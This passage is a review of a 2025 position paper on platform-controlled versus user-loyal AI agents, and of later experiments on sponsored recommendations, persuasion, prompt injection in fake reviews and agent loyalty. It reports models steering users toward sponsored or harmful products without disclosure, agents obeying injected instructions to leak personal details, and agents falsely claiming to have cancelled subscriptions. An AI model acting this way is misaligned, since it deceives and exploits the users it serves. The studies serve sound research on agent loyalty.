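# "Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents": The Position of Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar at ICML 2025

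## The paper and its view of online platforms

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* is a position paper about who should control AI agents, the programs that search, shop and send messages on a person's behalf. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue that if platform companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta control these agents, the agents will probably increase surveillance, make services harder to leave and entrench the companies that already dominate life online. They want researchers and governments to promote agents that users control and that work only for those users.

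Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar come from three disciplines. Sayash Kapoor is a computer scientist who did his doctorate at Princeton and wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* with Arvind Narayanan. According to his home page, he will join the University of California, Berkeley, in fall 2027. Noam Kolt, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, writes on law and AI. Seth Lazar is a philosopher who founded the MINT Lab, a research group on AI and liberal democracy. He is now a professor at Johns Hopkins and the Australian National University. Much of the paper's vocabulary of power and intermediaries comes from Lazar's earlier work.

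Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar posted a first version on the preprint server arXiv on 7 May 2025, as *Resist Platform-Controlled AI Agents and Champion User-Centric Agent Advocates*, and revised it on 19 June. In the May abstract, they wrote that platform companies' agents "could intensify surveillance", which they changed to "will likely deepen" in the final version. They also expanded the abstract's call for public access to computing power to include capable AI models that platform companies do not own. Kapoor and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vancouver on 17 July 2025, and it fills pages 81617 to 81633 of the conference proceedings.

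ICML runs a separate track for position papers, which argue for what the field should do instead of reporting new results. In its call for 2025 papers, ICML told reviewers to judge whether a position was compelling and deserved a wider hearing, "regardless of whether a reviewer agrees with the position". The paper's acceptance therefore does not show that reviewers agreed with its forecasts. The paper reports no experiments of its own. ICML also limited papers to eight pages and required an "Alternative Views" section answering at least one serious opponent. Kapoor and colleagues answer three groups of objections there, in a few sentences each.

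### Agents, platforms and other intermediaries

A language model agent is an AI system built around a language model that plans and carries out digital tasks with little human input. In a paper first titled *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) describe how the model repeatedly calls a software tool such as a web browser, evaluates the result, adds it to the text it is working from and chooses the next step. For example, if someone asks for a train ticket under a certain price, the agent might search several sites, fill in the forms and complete the booking.

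An agent that can operate a browser can in principle operate almost anything a person can reach through one. Lazar (2024), in the lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City*, called the end point of this development a universal intermediary, a single layer of software between a person and all digital technology. Its user would not need to know the right commands, or even know beforehand that a task was possible. Lazar cautioned that natural language might prove an awkward way to run a computer, and that security problems might limit how far anyone can rely on such agents.

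A platform company stands between users and the products, services, content or people they want to reach. Amazon stands between shoppers and sellers, and Google between searchers and websites. The paper also includes firms trying to replace the existing platforms, so its argument covers an AI company that has no shop or social network but is trying to become the place where people shop and socialise.

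Online platforms are a recent kind of intermediary, but intermediaries have existed for a very long time. "Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents" sorts them on three scales, using the legal term "principal" for the person or organisation on whose behalf an intermediary acts.

One scale concerns the intermediary's role. A representative acts for one principal, as a lawyer acts for a client. A go-between deals with both sides of an exchange and represents neither. A matchmaker is a go-between, and so is an online marketplace. (Lazar's lecture uses "go-between" for intermediaries of every sort; the 2025 paper narrows the word.)

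Another scale measures whose interests the intermediary serves, its principal's or someone else's. The intermediary's role doesn't determine this. A lawyer owes the client a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the client's interests before her own, but a lawyer who secretly takes money from the other side is still the client's representative while serving somebody else. Some matchmakers care about the couple and others about the fee. A marketplace serves its owner, whose interests partly overlap with those of buyers and sellers because the owner earns commission only when sales happen, but beyond that their interests diverge.

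The remaining scale runs from neutral to constitutive. A constitutive intermediary determines what the parties can do with each other. The lawyer is near the neutral end, because statutes, courts and the two sides themselves settle what the parties may agree on. The matchmaker has more influence, since she decides who meets whom, but after the introduction the couple can do as they like. The marketplace is at the constitutive end, because buyer and seller can exchange only the messages, prices and refunds that its software supports, and they can't haggle if it has no way to do so. Lazar's lecture gives a starker example from Horizons, Meta's virtual world. Meta surrounded each avatar with a boundary that others cannot cross, which made groping impossible, instead of making a rule against it.

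An online marketplace thus represents neither side, serves its owner, and determines what everyone else can do. Kapoor and colleagues hold that when two parties depend on dealing with each other and can do so only through a self-interested go-between, the go-between has arbitrary power over them. They object to its position itself, because a go-between that treats people decently this year could stop next year, and those people would have little say in it.

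### Four features of platform power

The paper describes four things that platform companies do with this position. The most familiar is surveillance. A company can record every exchange its software carries, and the usual design of recommender systems, the software that picks what each user sees, gives it a strong reason to. As Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues explain, such a system learns what a post or product is like from how large numbers of people react to it, and what a user is like by comparing her behaviour with everyone else's, so it works badly without constant logging of clicks and pauses. More users produce more data, which improves the recommendations and attracts still more users.

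Platform companies also arrange markets for their own profit. The owner of a marketplace controls how products rank in search and can sell its own goods alongside everyone else's. Much of the evidence that Kapoor and colleagues cite is about Amazon. They cite a 2021 investigation by The Markup, which reported in its headline that Amazon puts its own brands above better-rated products, and a 2023 study by Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay of self-preferencing in Amazon's search rankings. The Amazon case is well documented, but one company's conduct cannot show how common the practice is.

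Platforms also control attention through the same recommender systems. On a large social network, the software gathers candidate posts, scores each one mostly by how likely the user is to engage with it, and then adjusts the order. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues object that engagement reflects what people choose in the moment, which may differ from what they would choose with better information and more self-control. Many people, for example, deplore online outrage but click on it anyway. The same researchers grant that rigorous evidence on whether recommenders cause the ills of public debate is mixed, and Lazar adds in his lecture that many, perhaps most, of the troubles of digital life come from other users, whom the platform merely connects. These concessions still leave the narrower claim that a handful of companies decide what billions of people see, whatever the effects.

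Finally, platform companies make and enforce rules. They can demote a seller or ban an account, and people excluded from a large platform may lose access to a market or a circle of friends. Kapoor and colleagues cite the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie for the view that governance is the main product a platform offers. They acknowledge that most users do not feel oppressed by it. The rules are seldom onerous, the penalties are seldom severe, and platforms provide a lot of value. But they argue that people will mind more as platforms grow, and especially once agents mediate everything they do on a computer. Nothing in users' present attitudes supports this prediction.

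### The work behind the argument

Legal scholars worried about who would control shopping software well before language models could make purchases. In *Algorithmic Consumers*, Gal and Elkin-Koren (2017) imagined programs that notice a need, compare offers and complete the purchase, even reordering pet food when the bag runs low. They expected the largest platform companies to try to own these programs, for reasons that apply almost unchanged to language model agents. A platform's assistant would be the default and would combine many tasks, some of them already free, with each task adding to the company's data about the user. The company would also remain the gateway through which rivals had to reach customers.

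Gal and Elkin-Koren nevertheless disagreed with the scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, who thought platform control was inevitable, because they expected the useful data to shift from the internet to cars, homes and appliances, where no single firm could hold most of the sensors. They also thought that consumers who came to see a platform's assistant as serving its supplier might switch to one that served them.

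The hope in the 2025 paper has a different technical basis, which Lazar had set out in *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024). There he proposed "Attention Guardians", agents that filter online content for their user. A conventional recommender needs data on the behaviour of millions of people to guess what a post is about and who might want it, whereas a language model can read the post and ask the user what she cares about. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues developed the idea into a design for recommendation, which Kapoor and colleagues cite. If the design works, a newcomer without a platform's logs could compete on quality, and surveillance and size would no longer reinforce each other. Four problems stood in the way: finding content without centralised data, keeping computing costs down, modelling preferences reliably, and resisting prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page's text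 hijack the agent. "None looks prohibitive", they wrote, though the research had still to be done.

The legal scholar Rory Van Loo (2019) pointed out in *Digital Market Perfection* that sellers can hurt consumers by obstructing their automated assistants, and named Amazon, Comcast and Wells Fargo as companies able to do this. He concluded that the law should protect helpful intermediaries as well as consumers. Van Loo (2026) traces this gap in protection to the New Deal, when American legislation strengthened the unions that help workers and the stockbrokers that help investors but did nothing comparable for shoppers.

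Van Loo's earlier article also warns of a risk that complicates the case for loyal agents. Assistants could move millions of customers to a better offer at once, which he calls hyperswitching. This could make large markets volatile and put otherwise viable firms out of business. Managers who feared this might hoard cash or merge their firms into conglomerates. An agent loyal to its user would contribute to the problem at least as much as one that steers her towards its owner's products.

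### The argument in six premises

Kapoor and colleagues do not set out their case as a numbered argument. The list below is a reconstruction.

1. Language model agents will mediate most online activity. This is a forecast about both technology and habit: the agents have to become reliable and cheap enough, and people have to want them.

2. Whoever controls an agent shapes whom it serves. A user may give the instructions while a company decides how the agent weighs them against its own interests.

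3. Platform companies, present or would-be, will control agents by default. They have the money, data and engineers, and they already have the customers.

4. Such agents will harm users more than today's platforms do. The comparison matters, because an agent that merely reproduced existing harms would give little new cause for alarm. The authors do keep a weaker version in reserve: even some of the risks would be reason enough to promote an alternative.

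5. Developers can build loyal agents, and these would avoid the harms. Two claims sit together here, and the second could fail even if the first held.

6. Public models, open standards and market rules are needed to bring loyal agents about. If competition alone would produce them, most of the paper's policy programme would be unnecessary.

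## Platform agents and the harms expected of them

Kapoor and colleagues define platform agents as language model agents that the incentives of the platform economy have shaped into "constitutive go-betweens", which determine what people can do, instead of representing their users. A present or would-be platform company controls these agents and designs them to act in its own interests. Some agents will meet only part of this definition. Kapoor and colleagues put platform agents at one end of a continuum, with agents that serve only their users at the other.

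### How the harms would arise

Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to worsen all four features of platform power. They think surveillance harms people mainly by letting companies push them into acting against their own interests. Today's targeting is statistical, so an advert can raise sales across a population while hardly affecting any individual, and very few people who see it click. An agent that handles someone's email, calendar and shopping could learn about as much about her as a close friend knows. It might, for example, detect that she spends more freely after a bad day at work, and suggest an upgrade on such an evening.

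In markets, people can still bypass a platform. A guest who found a flat through Airbnb can arrange the next visit directly with the owner, and a shopper can read reviews elsewhere before buying. Someone who leaves these tasks to an agent stops checking, and the agent's owner can then favour its own products, or those of sellers who advertise or share revenue with it. Switching also gets harder, because over the years the agent learns preferences that its user has never written down, and a rival would have to start from nothing. Kapoor and colleagues saw the beginnings of this in 2025, when OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations and Google let Gemini draw on a user's search history. A loyal agent would build up the same knowledge, though, so this kind of lock-in depends on whether users can transfer that knowledge to another agent.

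Platform agents could also control what people read. Most people now get their news from several sites, but an agent browsing for them would choose what they see and summarise it in its own words. It could emphasise one side of a story or express mild disapproval of their taste in films, and Kapoor and colleagues think this would very likely change their beliefs and desires over time. As early evidence, Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues on opinionated autocorrect.

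The remaining harm is that companies could use agents to control what people do. Developers already train language models to refuse certain requests. If an agent handles everything a person does on a computer, the same techniques could stop her from doing whatever the company disapproves of. For example, an agent could refuse to write a post that a social network would otherwise have to delete. Skilled users can often defeat these guardrails, but Kapoor and colleagues argue that they hold well enough to constrain ordinary people. Guardrails also block fraud, so how much harm they do depends on which rules the company chooses and whether anyone can contest them.

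The argument about reading and rules rests mainly on what agents would be able to do. The experiments below concern steered purchases, which are easier to test.

### Why platform companies would control most agents

Kapoor and colleagues give four reasons for calling this the default path:

- New technologies tend to take the shape of the economy they emerge in. Platform companies dominate the digital economy and could lose that position if somebody else captures the market for agents.
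- These companies already have users. They don't have to find an audience, and they can train agents on records of how their users work.
- They have spent billions on AI models and want a return. Some may build agents just to stop competitors' agents from drawing away revenue and attention.
- Agents offer a rare chance to unseat an incumbent. That attracts challengers who want the same dominance, and incumbents will respond by buying them or undercutting them.

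In the paper's introduction they add that people may simply find it convenient to use an agent from a company they already know.

Together these give good reason to expect that platform companies will build agents and that many people will use them. They provide much less evidence about whether the agents will favour their owners. A company could charge a subscription and profit by being trustworthy. Whether it would profit more by steering its users depends on how much sellers will pay for the steering and how much it harms the users.

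### An illustration with headphones

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A buyer asks her agent for headphones. Pair A would be worth $30 to her after she has paid for it, and its seller pays no commission. Pair B would be worth $22 to her after the price, and its seller pays the agent's owner $12. Suppose the agent picks whichever pair has the higher score, where

score = value to the buyer + *w* × commission

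and *w* is the weight the agent puts on its owner's income. A scores 30 whatever *w* is. B scores 22 + 12*w*, so the agent picks B once 12*w* is more than 8, which means once *w* exceeds 2/3. The buyer then loses $8 and the owner gains $12.

An agent that weighs a dollar for its owner equally with a dollar for the buyer (*w* = 1) therefore picks the wrong pair for her. At *w* = 1/2 it still picks A, by 30 to 28, so a mild bias does no harm unless the products are close. But if the seller of B raises the commission to $24, the threshold falls to 1/3 and the mildly biased agent switches to B. The buyer would have trouble noticing, because B is still a good purchase and she would have to know about A to see that she had lost anything.

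### Experiments on sponsored recommendations

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 language models handle this kind of conflict. Each model played an assistant on a flight-booking site and had to recommend one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other. The researchers put the sponsorship in the system prompt, the hidden instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation starts. They worded it as a suggestion, so the model was free to put the customer first. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

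Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended it 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor. When a customer asked to book a particular airline, every model sometimes mentioned a sponsored alternative. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights, but when the models mentioned a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

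Wu and colleagues also tested whether models would recommend a harmful product. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models recommended the loans in at least 60% of trials. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended them in at most 1%, so a model can decline to follow a commercial instruction.

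Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The sponsored flight won 46.9% of the time among the open-weight models and 53.0% among the OpenAI ones. They then added about a sentence (some thirty tokens) to the user's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. This lowered the rates to 1.0% for the open-weight models and zero for the OpenAI ones.

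That remedy takes little effort, but its test was easy because the two flights differed mainly in price and the added sentence told the model to choose on price. A buyer of headphones may not know what to ask for, and a table can't help her if the platform has left out the best product. Maier and colleagues also tried their remedy only on flights. On payday loans, where they added no such sentence, the open-weight models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. The researchers argue, but did not test, that comparison tables wouldn't protect someone in financial distress, who is in no position to shop around.

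One result fits the headphones formula badly. When Maier and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the sponsored share by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 or more. The model followed the instruction to favour sponsors almost regardless of its owner's income, but did so less often when the customer seemed unable to pay. For a model like this, the owner's wording in the system prompt may matter more than how much the owner stands to earn.

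#### Simulated shoppers

Those experiments measured what a model recommends, while two others added a simulated customer. In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) built an audit for travel sites that earn commission. One language model, told to maximise commission, wrote a sales message for a holiday package. A second model played the traveller and rated the package for fit, trust, risk and urgency. A fixed formula turned the ratings into a yes or no. Liu then replaced the sales message with a bare statement of price, commission and extras, and compared the answers.

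Across 143 pairs, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points when a Qwen model played the traveller. With a Llama model the rise was 3.50 points, which was not statistically significant, although a later run with 270 pairs found a significant rise of 2.96 points. Liu had chosen packages close to the point where the traveller would change her mind, so the effect over all bookings would be smaller. However, Liu held the package fixed, and a real site could also steer people by choosing which packages to show.

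In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) looked at a subtler method, in which the assistant asks a biased question and then gives an honest recommendation. Suppose one pair of headphones is more comfortable, its rival is better in some other respect, and both have the same battery life. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A buyer who cares most about comfort will answer "comfort", but so will a buyer who cares most about the rival's strength and only slightly about comfort. The assistant recommends the comfortable pair to both, although the rival would suit the second buyer better.

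In 40 test cases, a neutral question led to a recommendation of the sponsored product 40% of the time. Telling the questioning model that the platform would benefit from a sale did not change that rate. When Li told it to leave out the rival's best feature, the rate rose to 70%, even though the model making the recommendation wasn't told which product had a sponsor. The biased question left the simulated buyer worse off in 12 cases and better off in none, but this harm occurred only when the questioning model was explicitly instructed to mislead. An auditor who checks only whether a recommendation fits the user's answers could miss the bias.

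Simulated shoppers can help isolate a mechanism like this one, but they can't show how often real people would fall for it or what it would cost them. Li invented the buyers' preferences, and Liu used a formula to set how much a persuasive message counted. Real travellers compare sites, read reviews and ask follow-up questions, and they may abandon an assistant after one bad booking. They may also trust a familiar assistant more than any formula would predict, so the true effects could be larger or smaller.

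#### Real shoppers

The best evidence from human participants comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the titles in a real catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from it. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had promoted.

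| Shopping method | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books ranked high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

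This is directly relevant to premise 4 because it compares an agent with the kind of platform people use today. Moving from search to chat made no significant difference by itself. Persuasion nearly tripled the sponsored share, and labels did not significantly reduce that share.

It is less clear how much the readers lost. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar instead of the book, and people the model had persuaded kept their books about as often as the rest. When they learned about the sponsorship, the share keeping the book fell by only about 5 points. But the researchers had picked the sponsored titles at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others. In the headphones example the sponsored product is worse, and a seller with a worse product has more reason to pay for promotion. The experiment shows that agents can redirect purchases on a large scale, but not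 how much people would lose when sellers bid to be recommended.

### Meta's Muse

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the commercial instructions. Muse, which Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, is an example of a personal agent that a large platform company has chosen to sell. Ortutay reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) that adults can message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, and that it can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for them.

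Muse runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer simulated in software, which holds the agent and the user's data. Each user has her own machine, but it is in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse also learns from conversations. Each user "decides how much access it gets", according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).

Muse's basic service is free, and Meta sells subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month to people who want it to do more, according to the Chinese technology site IT168 (*Meta推出个人AI代理Muse*, 2026). Meta has promised to keep conversations with Muse away from its advertising business (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, 2026). It does use the data to train its AI, according to Battelle (*Get An Agent Who Works For You*, 2026), though IT168 reports that users can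 opt out. Muse must ask before it makes a payment or sends an email.

Muse clearly meets the first condition for a platform agent. The user decides which accounts it may open, but Meta supplies the model, runs the machine and writes the terms, so Meta determines how Muse chooses between, for example, two flights.

The go-between condition is harder to judge. Muse represents the user when it negotiates with a shop, but it would become a go-between if Meta also took money from the shop. Muse is also less constitutive than a marketplace. IT168 reports that it can use its browser to reach services with no special connection to it, so Meta does not fully determine where its users can go.

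There is little evidence that Muse meets the last condition, a design that favours Meta. Subscriptions give Meta a reason to satisfy users, and the advertising promise removes one obvious motive for steering them. Training on users' data benefits Meta but doesn't by itself bias recommendations.

The promise may not last. Battelle, a critic of the large platforms, expects Meta to add advertising to Muse eventually and points to WhatsApp as a precedent. Meta has an obvious reason to do this, since it earns most of its money from advertising. Kapoor and colleagues would also object to Muse as it stands, because its users depend on Meta's continued restraint.

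Other companies already show advertising beside their AI's answers. According to Maier and colleagues, Google extended it to AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT in January 2026. By August, OpenAI had expanded the advertising to 31 European markets, according to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026). The marketing firm Goodie reports that OpenAI places sponsored items below the answer rather than in it. This is closer to the placement that had little effect on readers in Salvi and colleagues' study than to the persuasion that had a large effect.

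The wording of the answers still matters because, if OpenAI ever let sponsors influence them, sponsored recommendations would read as personal advice. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put 117 real shopping questions to the chatbots, three times each. When ChatGPT recommended products, it stated a preference in the first person ("my pick") 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini. The audit covered wording and sources, so it doesn't show that advertisers influenced the picks.

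### The objection that platform agents are no problem

Kapoor and colleagues consider three reasons why the harms might never occur. Agents may prove too unreliable or expensive for wide use. Websites may obstruct them with technical barriers or by demanding licences. And people may prefer platform agents because they are more convenient, better engineered and more secure.

The doubt about reliability was reasonable in mid-2025, but there is now much less reason for it. Muse can order groceries and call customer service for its user, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), and Meta can afford to offer the basic version free. Early reviews were positive, and the app soon topped app store downloads, as even Battelle acknowledges. People's habits have changed more slowly than the technology. At the launch, Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send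 emails and book travel* (2026) described Muse as one of the first mass-market agents from a major technology company, and noted that agents had yet to catch on widely outside programming. Premise 1, that agents will mediate *most* online activity, is still a forecast.

Websites have started to obstruct agents, and Amazon soon blocked Muse. But this may help platform agents more than it hinders them, because a company of Meta's size can offer a shop millions of customers in return for access, while a small developer of loyal agents has much less to bargain with. Shopify has already integrated Muse into its checkout, and Battelle expects Amazon and Meta to reach a deal and split the profits.

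The more serious objection is that platform agents are convenient. Hundreds of millions of people already use platform companies' chatbots although alternatives exist, and they may be making an informed choice. But their satisfaction is weak evidence that an agent is loyal to them. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues found that people who shopped by chat, including those the model was steering, were more satisfied than people who used search.

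In reply, Kapoor and colleagues fall back on the weaker version of premise 4, that some of the risks are reason enough to act, and add that developers should make agents as loyal as is feasible and safe. This is a sensible answer to uncertainty about how agents will develop, but it doesn't settle the question of convenience, because a loyal agent may be slower, more expensive or less capable. In the headphones example, the biased agent costs the buyer $8. If a loyal one would cost her $10 in fees and wasted time, she is better off with the biased one, at least for that purchase.

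## Agent advocates and the problem of loyalty to the user

An agent advocate is a language model agent that its user controls and that acts only in her interests. Kapoor and colleagues intend it to represent her rather than act as a go-between. Premise 5 is that developers can build such agents and that these would avoid the harms of the default path.

The definition requires that the user control the agent and that the agent serve her interests. An agent can meet either condition without the other. Suppose a bank hosts a budgeting agent and writes its instructions, which it can change at any time, but the law requires the bank to put the customer first. The agent then serves the customer's interests, although she doesn't control it. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes such a duty for conversational agents that behave like advisers, and suggests that the companies that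 design and deploy them could bear it.

A man with a gambling problem might run an agent on his own laptop and tell it to move his savings to a betting site. He would control the agent completely, and it would harm him by obeying. Erickson thinks a loyal agent should refuse to help with self-harm but only warn about vaping or gambling, and admits that the line is hard to draw. Kapoor and colleagues describe advocates as protecting "individual autonomy and choice", which suggests that they would usually let the user's wishes decide.

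The bank's agent is the harder case for Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar. Their objection that a platform could stop treating users well at any time has less force against a company with an enforceable fiduciary duty, which can't lawfully do that. Such an agent might give users much of what the authors want for them, without users having to run their own software.

### How an advocate would counter each harm

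To limit surveillance, an advocate could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could also browse a shop or social network on her behalf, show her the useful parts without the adverts, and block attempts to track her. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service*, make the technical case for keeping the agent on the device. A person's messages, meetings and location are already on her phone, while each platform sees only what happens in its own app. An agent on the phone could use all of this and send each service only what it needs. (Two of these authors work for Huawei, which sells phones.) A shop would still learn what the agent buys and where to deliver it.

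A buyer and a seller could each have an agent, and the two agents could negotiate directly over terms that a marketplace's software doesn't support. They would still need a matchmaking service to find each other. Kapoor and colleagues expect agents to be better than people at noticing when a matchmaker exploits them, and at switching to another.

Advocates could also make it easier to leave a service. An advocate might combine several social media feeds, or run a group chat across different messaging apps, so that a person could change apps without losing touch with friends who stay. It could also do some of the work of organising users to act together, which people rarely do because it takes too much effort.

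An advocate could change who controls attention by deciding on small payments for content. A reader might value an article at 20 cents but not think it worth the effort of deciding whether to pay. Her agent could read the article first and, if it wasn't worth the price, provably forget it, so that the publisher would lose nothing. This is hard to reconcile with the user's control, because the publisher needs proof that the agent kept no copy, which is harder to give when the reader owns the machine.

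An advocate would have no reason to enforce platforms' rules in advance, though a social network could still delete what the advocate's user posted.

### Whether developers can make agents loyal

Kapoor and colleagues concede that ensuring an agent's loyalty is "far from solved". Agents misread instructions or carry them out in ways nobody wanted. Some researchers oppose building autonomous agents at all. In *SovereignPA-Bench*, Liu (2026) measured how far 17 open-weight models fall short of loyalty to the user.

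Each model made bookings and purchases for a simulated user through a simulated platform. The user told it to take the cheapest option that met her requirements, share only what the service needed, and ask before sharing two named details. Liu counted a success only if the agent placed the right order, shared nothing unnecessary, got any consent it needed, spent only what it was authorized to spend, and reported the result accurately. An agent could meet all these conditions by asking the user about every step, so Liu counted unnecessary questions separately.

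The models succeeded in between 2% and 82% of 1,510 bookings. Google's Gemma-4-31B did best, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, almost four times as large, came second with 53%. A rule-based program that Liu wrote for the test scored 100% without asking an unnecessary question, so the tasks were solvable. The better models also tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions, partly because the smallest models got stuck repeating themselves.

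Liu also reran each booking with one thing changed, to see which kinds of pressure from a platform worked.

| Change to the platform | What the agents did | Without the change | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form with two extra "recommended" fields | Sent a detail the service didn't need | 2.4% | 58% |
| Review telling AI assistants to enter personal details | Sent at least one of those details | 0.7% | 41% |
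| Review telling AI assistants to book a pricier option | Booked it | 12% | 33% |
| Countdown and scarcity banner on the pricier option | Booked it | 11% | 14% |
| Pricier option ranked first and labelled as sponsored | Booked it | 11% | 12% |

The sponsored label had very little effect in Liu's experiment, but an operator's hidden instructions swayed most models in Wu and colleagues' flight experiments. This fits the argument for user control, since who writes the agent's instructions may matter more than what a web page displays. However, Liu's user had given the agent a clear rule, to buy the cheapest suitable option, and Liu did not test how much that rule helped.

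Agents submitted a detail that the user had asked to be consulted about in 22% of ordinary bookings. This was the most common breach, and it occurred without any pressure. Liu tried two remedies on two of the models. A checklist of the rules raised the success rate by 9 percentage points on one model and 5 on the other, and a filter that removed reviews, promotions and optional fields raised it by 5 and 4 points, respectively. In a separate test, the platform obstructed attempts to cancel a subscription. Agents failed to cancel 440 times, and in 184 of those cases they told the user that they had succeeded.

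Liu tested no proprietary models and turned reasoning off or kept it low, so the leading agents may do considerably better. The results still matter because Kapoor and colleagues want advocates to run on open-weight models. The test was also easy in one respect, because it measured whether agents follow explicit instructions, and real users leave many of their wishes unstated.

#### What the law adds

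Agency law, which governs people who act for others, has long dealt with the same problem of unstated wishes. Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that the duty of loyalty makes it unnecessary to list everything an agent must not do, because everything the agent does in that role must benefit the principal. If you send someone to buy goods for $10,000 and she finds them for $9,000, she can't keep the difference.

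They also separate loyalty from alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. In one example, a user wants a record player for under $500. The agent finds two identical players and chooses the more expensive one because its seller opposes cruelty to animals, a value the developer trained into the model. The agent has been helpful and apparently harmless, but it has spent more of the user's money to promote someone else's values. Running the agent at home wouldn't prevent this, because the model would still have the same training.

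Running an agent at home does help with another conflict that Riedl and Desai describe. As of February 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked platform and developer instructions above the user's. A company could therefore secretly tell a shopping agent to favour certain sellers, but a user who runs her own agent can write the higher-ranking instructions herself.

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, argued in the brief *Designing Loyalty* (August 2026) that both the companies that train models and those that offer agents to users should be fiduciaries, especially in areas such as finance and health. This would help most with hosted agents like the bank's. When a user runs the agent herself, only the model's developer would owe her this duty. A duty of loyalty also mainly forbids self-dealing, so it would do less about many of the failures Liu recorded,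 which look like plain mistakes.

In response, Kapoor and colleagues point to their policy proposals. Those proposals might give more people access to advocates, and credentials might certify which ones are trustworthy, but developers would still have to make the agents loyal.

### The profit motive and OpenClaw

A company that builds advocates has to make money. Kapoor and colleagues accept that it might start out loyal to users and later turn its product into a platform agent. They also accept that earlier attempts to decentralise digital services often failed. They reply that open-weight models would leave users less exposed to that change, and they think conditions are better now because a company with a capable enough model can build an agent that works across platforms without the platforms' cooperation.

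OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run themselves, shows how this might work. Battelle (2026) writes in *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?* that by March 2026 it was popular in China, where people called using it "raising lobsters". This is a commentator's impression rather than a count of users. Battelle worries about the profit motive. In 2024, he wrote that agents for travel or insurance bills would not work if they depended on the business models of the large technology companies.

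OpenClaw has a foundation, which makes a sudden change of business model less likely. If the foundation changed course, users could keep the old version or build a new one from the published code, though someone would have to maintain it. Sponsors may still influence what gets built. The business software company Red Hat became a sponsor in September 2026, and Watt (2026), in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation*, lists the company's aims as enterprise readiness, governance and security while agents are running. These are mainly the concerns of companies that deploy agents, though better security would help everyone.

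Security is a serious concern for any agent that holds passwords and reads web pages, because those pages can contain hidden instructions like the ones in Liu's fake reviews. A person who runs her own agent also has no company security team to protect her. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that version 2.0 changed OpenClaw's security, installation and memory. The October release, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1*, added full backups, and the project's documentation has pages on trust boundaries and handling secrets. None of this shows how often attacks succeed.

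OpenClaw nearly meets the first condition for an agent advocate. The user runs it and can inspect or change its code, which nobody outside Meta can do with Muse. But if she connects it to a commercial model over the internet, that model's owner receives her data and sets the terms. Whether OpenClaw meets the second condition depends largely on the model she chooses. The agent can leak her details or misreport what it has done even if no owner profits by steering her.

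### When a loyal agent is a weaker negotiator

An advocate running on a small model at home may face a shop's agent running on a large one in a data centre. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated such encounters by having language models haggle over real electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents were given the retail price. The buyer's agent was also given its budget, and the seller's agent an estimate of the wholesale cost.

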